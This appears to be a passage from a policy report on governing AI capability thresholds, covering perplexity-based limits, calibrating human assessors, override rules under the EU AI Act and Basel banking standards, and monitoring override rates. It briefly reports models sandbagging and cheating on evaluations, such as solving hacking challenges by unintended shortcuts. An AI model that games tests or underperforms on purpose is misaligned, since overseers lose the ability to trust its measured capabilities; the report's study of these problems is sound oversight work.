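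A developer could decide in advance how to count results when a model cheats. OpenAI already suggests that staff who can't prevent sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, use a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. An equivalent rule for cheating might be to report every count and compare the highest with the threshold. This would trigger more false alarms, but would stop anyone from choosing a count after seeing which side of the threshold each falls on.

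Faulty test questions can also hide that a model has crossed a threshold. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to compare models. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that wrote only correct code might have scored just 84%, and so could have fallen short of an 85% threshold.

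OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. The other fault lowers them, so no simple correction can fix both. Experts had to examine individual problems to find either fault, but the right use of their judgement was to retire the test for every model.

### A common limit based on prediction

Partly because tests like these become less useful over time, OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure that is much harder to dispute. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen before, and a lower value means better predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to help set shared safety standards.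 He published OpenAI's own figures to start the process.

The table shows levels of log-perplexity, the form in which OpenAI reports the measure, and the abilities that The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists for each level. The middle column converts log-perplexity, assuming natural logarithms, into the probability that a model typically assigned to the token that came next.

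| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

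Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor what models do. That milestone might be a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to exceed a limit.

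One advantage of a perplexity limit is that a company can calculate perplexity automatically, without judging whether a model cheated or whether a simulated attack was realistic, so assessors' results would differ little. The limit would also apply before anyone knows which dangerous abilities a model will have, and Pachocki warns that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

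Mowshowitz supports publishing the figures but points out a serious limitation: perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and much recent progress came from later stages that teach it to reason. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have let through nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and, partly because of it, wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. But these would presumably include the kind of test that needs interpreting.

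The numbers are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated them on text from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Another developer would use different text and might divide it into tokens differently. Changing the test text could easily make a bigger difference than the 0.04 between OpenAI's figures of 0.80 and 0.76. The trend within OpenAI's own figures is also disputed. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

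Nobody knows where to set a limit on perplexity either. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and the lowest achievable value is unknown. Therefore, as with today's indicative thresholds, no record connects a given score with harm. Perplexity would be a more consistent measure, but it is less directly related to the danger.

The proposal also leaves room for discretion where it matters most. A company that reached the limit would stop until someone decided that monitoring had improved enough. That decision looks much like the one OpenAI made about Astra's safeguards in September. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the plan, and according to InfoCom, OpenAI has not settled how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

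## Calibrating the assessors

A committee's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold may depend on who is on the committee, just as the insurance premiums described earlier depended on the underwriter. Schools and exam boards have spent years trying to reduce this kind of disagreement, and their experience is a fair guide to what works.

### Why trained assessors disagree

Morin, Black and colleagues, in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, had seven groups of experienced examiners in England mark and review exam scripts in biology and English language. They then met the examiners to discuss 120 answers, chosen mainly because the marks varied. Some disagreements arose because examiners had broken the marking rules or misread an answer, mistakes that more care would prevent. Other disagreements were legitimate. Sometimes an answer was too unclear to show what the pupil meant,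 which was the most common problem in biology. In English, the mark scheme was more often too vague to settle what an answer was worth.

Assessors in AI safety can lack evidence or disagree about definitions. When Gemini 3 Pro solved two security challenges by an unintended shortcut, experts had to infer whether it could have succeeded the intended way. Another test might have helped them, but more training wouldn't have helped much. If two reviewers disagree about what counts as "severe" harm, more testing won't help, and they need to agree on a definition.

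Ofqual's study *Key stage 2 writing moderation* (Cuff, Howard and colleagues, 2018) shows what happens when assessors don't share a definition. In 2017, the researchers watched moderators check teachers' assessments of 11-year-olds' writing during one school visit in each of 12 local authorities. They also interviewed 63 people, including 20 moderators. Pupils then had to satisfy every statement in the framework. The exception for "a particular weakness" came a year later, so the moderators had less discretion than they would under the later rules.

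The moderators still applied the standard in different ways. One began with "a gut feeling" and checked the criteria afterwards. Others looked for creativity or asked whether the writing engaged them, although neither was among the criteria. Some wanted to hear about the pupil's personality first. Moderators usually read three to five pieces of writing for each pupil, but the kind of evidence varied. In one school, they changed a teacher's judgement because of spelling mistakes in a pupil's drafts, but moderators seemed to have access to separate draft books on only three of the 12 visits.

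Cuff and colleagues did not give the same work to several moderators, so they could not measure how often moderators disagreed. They inferred from the differences in practice that judgements were probably less consistent than they could have been. This inference seems reasonable, but 12 visits can't show how many pupils got the wrong result.

### Worked examples and qualifying exercises

The simplest remedy is to show all assessors the same examples. Devon County Council publishes collections of pupils' writing, each with the correct standard and a commentary explaining why it meets that standard and what prevents it from meeting the next one. The explanation of why it misses the next standard is especially useful, because assessors mostly disagree about cases near a boundary.

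A qualifying exercise then tests whether people can apply the standard to examples they haven't seen. Prospective moderators in England had to sort three collections of work into three standards. *One in eight Sats moderators fails training test* (Ward, 2018) reports that only 33% of ordinary moderators classified all three correctly in 2017, compared with 88% in 2018, when they had two attempts. If nothing else had changed and the attempts were independent, a second attempt would have raised the pass rate to about 55%, so it probably explains only part of the improvement. Better training may explain the rest, but the authorities had also changed the sample work.

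The 2017 test may have been at fault. Many moderators got two collections right but failed on the same third one, which several people told Cuff and colleagues was borderline. Test writers should check their answer key when many trained people give the same "wrong" answer.

### Second opinions

In independent double assessment, two people judge a case without knowing each other's conclusion, and a third person settles any disagreement. Morin and colleagues did this when they sorted the disputed exam answers by cause. Comparing the two judgements reveals noise directly, and averaging them reduces it. In the earlier example of five assessors, averaging two independent ratings would reduce the average squared error from 3 to 2, and averaging ten would reduce it to 1.2. Adding more assessors could not reduce it below 1, because that part of the error comes from bias.

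Moderation is usually less independent because the moderator knows what the teacher decided and may have to defend a different view to the teacher in person. Cuff and colleagues thought this might pressure moderators to agree, although teachers could also point out evidence that a moderator had missed. By writing down a judgement before talking to the teacher, a moderator could get most of the benefit of both independence and the teacher's evidence.

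In Suffolk Learning's *2024 KS2 Writing Moderation Feedback* (2024), 25 moderators checked 512 teacher assessments. They agreed with 79%, lowered 13% and raised 8%. Two assessors working independently would probably have agreed less often.

The Suffolk figures also show that averages can hide noise. Moderators moved 28 pupils up to the expected standard and 27 below it, so they disagreed with teachers about 55 pupils, yet the number who reached the standard changed only from 357 to 358. At the highest standard, however, teachers seemed generous, since moderators lowered 32 of the 85 pupils whom teachers had placed there.

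These disagreements arise from the task as well as from the people doing it. Ofqual (2018) reports 99.4% agreement with the correct mark across 6.1 million marked items on England's national tests. But a determination about an AI model is much more like judging a year's writing than marking a single test question.

### Comparing cases with each other

In comparative judgement, assessors see two cases at a time and say which is better, or more dangerous, instead of scoring each one. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a scale. If assessors pick case A over case B three times out of four, and case B over case C equally often, the odds are 3 to 1 in each comparison. The usual statistical model then predicts odds of 9 to 1 that an assessor will pick A over C.

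An assessor's strictness doesn't matter in comparative judgement, because someone who would mark every case two points too low still puts them in the same order. But the method can't correct for assessors who value different things. A moderator who cares too much about spelling will keep choosing the better speller. Cuff and colleagues report that England's testing agency planned small pilots of the method for pupils' writing.

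A ranking also doesn't show where the threshold is. To locate it, assessors need reference cases that they have already judged to be above or below it. A committee could ask whether a new AI model is better at cyberattacks than a model it previously placed just below the threshold. It should keep the same reference for several years. If it compared each model only with the last one it cleared, it could repeat the mistake of NASA's managers, who accepted a series of small increases in damage.

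### Correcting for strict and lenient assessors

If assessors do give scores, an organisation can estimate how strict each one is and adjust for it. Comparing their average scores isn't enough. *Two cultures* (Kenna, 2020) describes a university funding competition in which one assessor's average mark was about half another's. The first assessor might have been stricter, or might have had worse proposals to read.

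MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration with confidence*, solve this problem by using the cases that assessors share. They assume that

score = true value + assessor's bias + random error.

The "Calibrate with Confidence" algorithm finds the true values and biases that minimise the sum of the squared random errors. Assessors state how uncertain they are about each score, and the algorithm weights the score by one over the square of that uncertainty. A score with an uncertainty of 5 points therefore counts four times as much as one with an uncertainty of 10.

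Suppose Ruth and Tom rate the danger of four AI models from 0 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more requires strong safeguards. Both rate models W and X, but only Ruth rates Y and only Tom rates Z. They are equally confident in their ratings.

| Model | Ruth | Tom | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| X | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Y | 5 | – | 6 |
| Z | – | 6 | 5 |

Tom rates W one point higher than Ruth does and X three points higher, or two on average. If we assume their biases cancel out, Ruth rates one point too low and Tom one point too high. The uncorrected ratings would put strong safeguards on Z but not Y, and the corrected ones do the opposite.

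We can tell from the ratings that Tom judges danger more severely than Ruth, but not which of them is right. If Tom's standard is correct, Y should get 7 and Z should get 6, so both need safeguards. If Ruth's is correct, they should get 5 and 4, and neither needs them. The equation fits equally well if we add any number to all the true values and subtract it from all the biases. The algorithm can therefore make assessors consistent with each other, but we need outside evidence to make their ratings correct.

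It also needs assessors to be linked by shared cases, directly or through other assessors. If Ruth and Tom shared no cases and had no colleagues linking them, nobody could compare their standards this way.

MacKay and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with 15 assessors and 3,000 items scored out of 100. With two assessors per item, simple averages were wrong by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with simple averaging, but only two or three with a correction for bias. Using the assessors' stated confidence reduced the error by about another point. The test favours the algorithm because they generated the scores from the equation it assumes.

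They also tried it on adapted data from a funding competition, in which two of 11 assessors reviewed each of the 43 proposals. The assessors' estimated biases ranged from 25 points too low to 18 too high, and correcting them would have changed five of the ten winners. However, they could not establish statistically that the corrected results were better than simple averages. Only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten, and two assessors per proposal provided too little information to identify the rest by any method.

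Two of the algorithm's other weaknesses would matter in safety reviews. It gives more influence to people who overstate their confidence, and it treats a strict assessor as equally strict about everything. A reviewer might be strict about cyberattacks but lenient about biology.

### Consistent graders can be wrong

Language models can mark the same essay repeatedly, which makes it easier to distinguish consistency from correctness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Most ranked the essays almost identically each time. But the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below, and averaging one model's repeated scores did not correct this. Every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so this common measure of agreement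 did not show how much the models differed in strictness.

The remedy was to compare each model's scores with human scores on a set of anchor essays, then subtract the model's average error from its later scores. On other essays, the models' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so ten anchors provided more than three-quarters of the improvement that 100 did. The remaining error was large because the models' errors also varied from essay to essay, and subtracting an average does not correct that variation.

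The audit's test of anchors was exploratory, since Sunkavalli added it after registering the main hypotheses. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, with no record of who marked the essays, so they may not be correct either.

Correcting a strict grader can make matters worse when one kind of mistake is much more serious than the other. Sunkavalli checked one strict model's decisions against a pass mark of 600.

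| Share of all essays | Uncorrected | Corrected with 100 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly failed | 56% | 10% |
| Wrongly passed | 1% | 16% |

The correction reduced mistakes from 57% to 26% of essays. But suppose the essays were AI models, a fail meant strong safeguards, and one miss were as bad as ten false alarms. The correction would then increase the harm from mistakes per 100 cases from the equivalent of 66 false alarms to 170, because the grader's strictness had acted as a safety margin. A company should still correct for that strictness, since otherwise the margin would depend on which grader it used, but it should then make the threshold stricter to account for misses being worse than false alarms.

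Standards can also change without warning. One update within a family of language models lowered scores by 133 points. Re-marking 20 anchor essays usually detected four of the five version changes Sunkavalli examined, but the smallest needed about 100. A committee could use the same kind of check when its members change.

### Separate questions before an overall verdict

An assessor who forms an early impression may interpret all the later evidence to fit it. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, by Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposes the **mediating assessments protocol** to prevent this. Decision-makers first choose a few important questions. They then score each one on its own evidence, without letting the other scores or each other's views influence them. They discuss the overall decision only once they have all the scores, unless they discover something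 that settles it immediately, such as fraud at a company they plan to buy.

The idea comes from Kahneman's work on interviews in the Israeli Army in the 1950s. He replaced interviewers' overall ratings with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted recruits' performance better than the overall ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with them gave the best predictions. The protocol therefore allows assessors to use intuitive judgement, but only after they have given the separate scores.

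There is much less evidence for the full protocol. Lovallo describes a venture capital firm whose members believed the protocol had led to better investments, but says measuring the effects will take years. Sunkavalli's audit offers some indirect support. When language models scored five writing skills in separate requests instead of all at once, the tendency for one score to influence the others fell by about half. That test was also exploratory, and people may not behave the same way.

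### A proposal for determination committees

None of the AI developers' documents discussed earlier reports a test of these methods on a committee that makes determinations. The following procedure is therefore a proposal.

The committee would start with files on about ten past models, including some that came close to a threshold. Each file would contain the test results and transcripts, without the model's name, and a commentary like those on pupils' writing. The best files would be about models whose abilities became clearer after release, for example because users got them to do something that testers hadn't. Since few models have crossed the highest thresholds, some files would have to be fictional.

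New members would then judge files they hadn't seen. Three files would be too few, because someone who guessed between "crossed" and "not crossed" would get all three right one time in eight. With eight files and a pass mark of seven, a guesser would pass about 4% of the time, and a member who is right 90% of the time would pass about 81% of the time.

For a real model, members would first answer separate questions, which for cyberattacks might be whether the model can find unknown flaws, whether it can complete an attack without help, and whether the testing showed its full ability. Before any discussion, each member would then privately write down the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose three members write 2%, 5% and 40%. The average is about 16%, above the 9% at which safeguards were worthwhile in the earlier example, but the median is 5%, which is below it. The committee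 should choose how to combine the answers before it sees them. A gap this wide is also a good reason to order more tests.

Correcting individual members' ratings for strictness would probably help little at this scale. If each rating on a ten-point scale has a random error of about 1.5 points, the estimated difference in strictness between two members who rate the same ten files would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is precise enough to identify a very lenient member, but small corrections would mostly reflect chance.

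The most serious objection is that calibration could spread a mistake. If a company writes overly lenient answers to its own practice files, the exercise will train members to be lenient and reject those who aren't. Their agreement would then look like evidence that they were right. Outside experts should therefore help write the answers, and the company should revise them when new evidence about a model appears. A member who keeps disagreeing with the answers may be a poor assessor, but the committee should examine her reasons before replacing her, because she may have noticed an error that everyone else shares.

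## Requiring grounds, reasons and sign-off

Calibration can bring a committee's members to the same standard, but a launch can still put all of them under the same pressure. A written rule can limit how they respond. Such rules can differ in which grounds for an override they allow, who has to prove the case, who signs, and who sees the record. When Lawrence Mulloy waived the launch constraint on Challenger's boosters, he chose the grounds and made the decision himself, and his superiors did not know about the waiver.

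The table compares three rules. Two are in the European Union's AI Act, and the third is an international standard for banks.

| | Very large AI models (EU) | AI systems for sensitive uses (EU) | Bank credit ratings (Basel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Mainly that the model is less capable than the leading ones | Four stated conditions | Left to the bank |
| Burden of proof | On the developer | On the developer, if an authority asks | Left to the bank |
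| Who decides | The European Commission | The developer | Staff named by the bank |
| Who sees the record | The developer and the Commission | Authorities on request; the public sees only the condition | The bank, which must track overrides separately |

The burden of proof can matter more than the grounds for an override. If the evidence is inconclusive in six cases out of ten, the outcome in those six depends on who bears the burden, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch.

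### The EU's presumption about very large models

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations). A company can estimate this number before training ends, and it is much harder to dispute than the result of a hacking test. But it measures the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

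The Act therefore allows exceptions in both directions. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. In both cases the Commission makes the decision, rather than the developer, which has a product to sell.

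In its guidelines on these articles, the European Commission (2025) says the main ground for contesting the presumption is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer should support this with actual or forecast benchmark results, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Safeguards don't count, so a company can't avoid the classification by promising that its model will refuse dangerous requests. This exclusion is sensible because users may find a way past the refusals. It also keeps the decision to classify a model separate from the safeguards that the classification requires.

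Filing an argument does not suspend the developer's duties. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, but because the duties continue, a developer has little reason to file a weak argument just to gain time. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, it sends a draft decision so that the developer can respond. If it accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. The Commission gives reasons in either case. These guidelines aren't legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

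The main ground depends on what competitors have done, so it is open to the same objection as OpenAI's marginal-risk clause. The Commission expects the level of the "most advanced models" to rise over time. A model that counts as high-risk this year might lose that classification if another company released an equally capable one in two years, even though the first model could still be just as useful to an attacker.

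The threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that it dates from 2023 and that tens of models were expected to cross it within months. If 40 models were above the threshold and only ten matched the leaders, the other 30 would each have a good case for an exception, and the word "exceptionally" would no longer fit. The better remedy is to revise the threshold for everyone, which Article 51 requires the Commission to do when necessary. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one.

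Outsiders will also find it hard to judge how the Commission uses its power. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not a list of the exceptions it has granted. If a model is missing from the list, the public can't tell whether it was below the threshold or the Commission accepted an argument for exempting it.

### Developers that exempt their own systems

The Act trusts developers much more when it comes to AI systems for sensitive uses, such as identifying people by their faces or marking exams. It normally classifies the uses on its list as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, however, a developer can decide for itself that a listed system poses no significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

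- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A developer that uses the exception must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

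Applying these stated grounds still takes judgement. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, considers a language model that proposes law exam grades for an examiner to review. Nagl thinks this system is unlikely to avoid being classed as high-risk, because the proposed grade influences the examiner's decision. A developer could instead call the proposal preparatory work and release the system as exempt, without needing anyone's approval beforehand.

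In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It kept the four conditions and the duty to write an assessment but reduced what the public can see. The earlier list of information for the database, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, included "a short summary of the grounds" for treating the system as not high-risk. The new law deleted that item. According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the entry must still state which condition the developer relied on, so a reader may learn that a system does "preparatory" work but not why the developer thinks so.

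The lawmakers argued that registration should be simpler and cheaper, and that authorities can still request the full assessment. This is reasonable if authorities know which assessments to request. Suppose developers register 1,000 systems as exempt, 100 of them wrongly. An authority that checks 50 files at random will find about five of the 100. If summaries, or tips from journalists who had read them, helped it choose 50 files of which 30% were wrong, it would find 15. The short summaries might well have been too vague to help this much, but deleting them saved each developer only a few sentences of work.

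It is too early to know how developers will use the exception. The amending law postponed the rules for listed uses until 2 December 2027. The European Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidance with practical examples, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft when the public consultation closed in July.

### Named officers at banks

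Banks have worked under written rules on overrides for much longer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, accepts that statistical models make mistakes because they use only some of the available information. Tasche (2012) quotes the Committee's 2006 rule in *Bounds for rating override rates*. If experts rate borrowers, the bank must state when officers may override the rating, to what extent, and which officers may do so. If a model rates them, the bank must name the staff who approve overrides and separately track how the overridden ratings perform.

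The rule for models also requires banks to monitor cases in which staff left out a variable or altered an input. Either can produce the same result as an override without looking like one. An AI developer can do something similar by leaving out test runs in which the model cheated. Under a similar rule, Google DeepMind's log of overrides would also include the two shortcut solutions that its experts counted for Gemini 3 Pro. The experts may have been right to count them, but a log would let someone check whether such choices usually favour a launch.

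Tasche describes a typical process in which a model proposes a rating and a credit expert or committee accepts or rejects it. Experts who reject it must record both ratings, why they rejected the first and why they chose the second. The last explanation is easy to leave out, but it is needed because showing that a borrower doesn't deserve a grade of 4 doesn't establish that it deserves a 7.

Many banks add their own limits. Some let experts move a borrower only to a riskier grade, which is the one-way right discussed in the theory section. Others forbid small changes, because people can't reliably tell neighbouring grades apart. This stops officers from fiddling with borderline cases, but an officer who thinks a borrower deserves one grade more may exaggerate and give two. The user guide for the LS/CMI, the probation tool discussed earlier, instead caps downward overrides at one band, which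 limits the harm from any one mistake.

Basel leaves the grounds to each bank but requires the bank to write them down, so an inspector can compare them with what its officers did. California's SB-53 takes a related approach with AI developers. As Stelling and colleagues explain, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. But it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a company that has promised only to act "as appropriate" will be hard to fine. The fines could also encourage companies to make vaguer promises. A minimum list of what a framework must specify, including who may override a test result, would reduce this problem.

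Stelling and colleagues also found that some developers had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, which is another reason to record revisions alongside overrides.

### Whether giving reasons helps

There is little evidence that written reasons improve overrides. US federal probation officers must give written reasons for overrides made on unspecified grounds, yet the 2016 comparison described earlier found no sign that officers had picked out riskier people. The overrides might have been worse without this requirement, but it didn't make them good. Publishing his reasons also didn't stop Peter Marks from overruling the FDA's reviewers on Elevidys twice.

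Evidence from banks is also inconclusive. Tasche cites a study by Brown and colleagues (2012), which suggested that loan officers' widespread use of discretion may not make credit assessments more accurate. He suggests this could be because most of the banks in the study did not have to follow Basel's minimum requirements for banks that use their own ratings. This explanation suited his employer, the UK's financial regulator, but it could be true. Testing it would require comparing those banks with similar ones that had to follow the requirements.

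The experiments on predicting demand are more encouraging, although they did not test written reasons. They suggest that a form should ask only for what the reviewer knows that the test did not measure. If the form asked "Why do you disagree with the result?", she might give every argument she could think of, including those based on things the test had already measured.

The effect of giving reasons probably also depends on whether the organisation holds reviewers accountable for the outcomes of their decisions or for the process by which they reached them. Outcomes are a poor guide when there are few of them, even though judging by them seems fairer. Suppose safeguards are worthwhile when a model has more than a 9% chance of being dangerous. A careful reviewer who clears only models with a 5% chance is making good decisions, but on average one in 20 of those models will still be dangerous.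 A reckless reviewer who clears three models with a 30% chance each has a 34% chance that all three are harmless. An organisation that judged them by outcomes could easily punish the careful reviewer and promote the reckless one.

German courts mostly check the process when they review law exams. According to Nagl, they examine in full whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong. On matters such as how persuasive an answer is, they check only whether the examiner read the whole script correctly, applied the same standards to everyone, and avoided contradictions and improper considerations. Courts have good reason to be cautious about judging the grade itself. In a study Nagl cites, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 mock exam scripts without a point scheme, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Checking the process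 rules out some bad decisions, but much of that disagreement could remain.

A process check can also turn into a check of the paperwork. German examination law partly remedies this by entitling candidates to the essential reasons for their grade and requiring the examiners themselves to reconsider it if a candidate raises substantiated objections. Giving written reasons doesn't release the examiners from that duty. A safety committee could likewise require the people who signed an override to reconsider it when a colleague presents new evidence against it, rather than let them point to the reasons they gave earlier.

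A second signature helps only if the second person makes a separate judgement. Nagl notes that graders tend towards a grade they have already seen. Suppose the first reviewer approves 20% of the bad overrides she receives. If a second reviewer is equally good and works independently, 4% get past both. If he instead copies her decision three times out of four, 16% do. English schools needed two signatures for each subject's grades in 2020, but this did not prevent generous grading.

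### Forms and stock phrases

Critics of forms argue, probably rightly, that staff will learn which phrases get an override approved and paste them in every time. "Unmet medical need" and "cannot rule out" could easily be used this way. A language model can write a long, specific-sounding justification for nearly any decision, so length and fluency are no longer signs of effort.

Asking for facts that someone can check would help. A colleague can check "The model completed none of 25 simulated attacks" against the records of those attempts, whereas "Expert review indicates limited real-world risk" is so vague that it would be hard to prove false.

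An organisation can also test whether its reasons are specific. It could remove the models' names from five old override records and ask an expert who knows the models to match each reason to the right model. Someone guessing would match one correctly on average, and all five only once in 120 attempts. If the expert does little better than guessing, the reasons are interchangeable and the form isn't working. Specific reasons can still be wrong, so this test identifies only the emptiest reasons.

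Tasche points out that the reasons for overrides may reveal risks that a model doesn't capture. If reviewers keep giving the same reason and it proves sound, the organisation should add it to the standard test.

### A one-page override record

The record below is for a downward override of a cyberattack test on a fictional model, Kestrel 2. The right-hand column gives the failure each field is meant to prevent. Earlier sections describe most of these failures.

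| Field | Entry | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Solved 9 of 12 hacking challenges, or 7 without two shortcut solutions | Choosing the most convenient way to count |
| Threshold | 8 of 12, fixed on 3 November, before the first run | Moving the threshold after seeing the score |
| Decision | Treat as below the capability threshold; keep monitoring users | Removing every safeguard because of one favourable finding |
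| New evidence | Completed none of 25 simulated attacks on whole networks, with help from two outside teams. A model just above the capability threshold completed 3 | Reasons that would fit any model |
| Why the test missed it | Each challenge takes an expert under an hour; a whole attack takes about 30 hours | Counting the same evidence twice |
| Chance of danger | Three reviewers privately wrote 3%, 4% and 15%. The average is 7%; the limit, set in advance, is 9% | Phrases such as "cannot rule out" that hide the probability |
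| Dissent | Reviewer 3: the outside teams had two weeks, but real attackers will have months | Objections that never reach senior managers, as at Thiokol |
| Signed by | Head of security testing, who has no role in the launch; copy to the board | One official imposing a constraint and waiving it |
| Expiry date | 12 April, or earlier if the model gets more training or new tools | An exception that outlasts its evidence |
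| What would show it wrong | Anyone gets the model to complete one simulated attack | Finding a new reason after the first one fails, as with Elevidys |

A reader can check the reasoning from this page. The model used for comparison completed 12% of its attacks. If Kestrel 2 were equally capable and the attempts were independent, it would fail all 25 about 4% of the time. If harmless models nearly always fail, this result is about 24 times as likely from a harmless model as from one as capable as the comparison model, well above the ratio of 8.9 needed for a downward override in the theory section. With only ten attempts, all failed, the ratio would have been about 3.6, and the right decision would have been to keep the safeguards.

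The page also shows where the decision is weak, so someone who disagrees with it can identify which number to dispute. Three successes in 25 is a rough estimate of what the other model can do. If the networks resembled each other, one blind spot could have caused many of the failures. The limit of 9% is based on treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were 20 times as bad, the limit would be about 5%, and the reviewers' average of 7% would exceed it.

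An expiry date alone would not have stopped Mulloy, who waived the constraint for one flight after another. The rule should therefore require new evidence and a different person's signature for each renewal. A field stating what would end the exception would have been more useful at NASA, where damage beyond the calculated maximum would have ended it.

A company should publish the record with the model's safety report, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The company will probably resist publishing the dissent, and reviewers may write less frankly if they expect journalists to read it. One compromise is to publish the number of dissenters and a summary they have approved, and give the full text of the dissent to the board and the regulator.

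Upward overrides need a lighter procedure. Requiring a full page of justification would discourage people from raising concerns late in a launch, when evidence may be incomplete. A committee member could instead impose safeguards for 30 days by writing one sentence about what worried her, and the committee would need to complete the full record only to keep the safeguards longer.

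## Monitoring override rates and outcomes

An override can look reasonable on its own and still be part of a bad pattern. If a company clears eight flagged models in a row, each for a plausible reason, someone has to compare the eight records to notice that the company has never upheld a warning.

### What to count

The override rate depends on the denominator. In the earlier example of 100 AI models, a reviewer who clears seven of the 17 flagged models has overridden 7% of all results but 41% of the warnings. The second figure is more useful if the main worry is that reviewers dismiss warnings. A company should report upward and downward overrides separately, each as a share of the results that reviewers could have overridden in that direction.

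An overall rate can also hide one unusual reviewer. Suppose four reviewers decide 100 cases each and override 20 in total, which is the 5% their organisation expected. If one of them made 14 of those overrides, her rate is 14% and her colleagues' combined rate is 2%. She may get harder cases, but somebody should check. Breaking the figures down by developer could show whether some companies get more exemptions than others, as graduates' children did in Florida. The distance between each score and the threshold shows whether reviewers mostly settle borderline cases or reverse clear results.

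The log should also include cases that reviewers examined and left unchanged. Without them, nobody can tell whether the models a reviewer cleared turned out to be safer than similarly scored models the reviewer held back. The log should record later outcomes too, although some decisions make those outcomes impossible to observe.

### Bad judgement or a bad test

Tasche points out that if a bank's experts override more ratings than its statistical model should get wrong, either they are changing correct ratings or the model is worse than the bank thought. Later defaults can help show which. If the final ratings predict defaults better than the model's ratings did, the model needs improving. If they predict defaults less well, the bank should change its override rules.

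The direction of overrides also matters. If most of them rate borrowers as safer than the model did, the model may be overstating everyone's risk, and the bank should correct the model instead of adjusting one borrower at a time. But if borrowers default at least as often as the model predicted, the experts are probably too generous. A single case proves very little. Even if experts move a borrower from the worst grade to the best and the borrower promptly defaults, the default could in principle be bad luck.

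A low rate is ambiguous too, because reviewers may have stopped looking for mistakes.

### Deriving a limit from a test's accuracy

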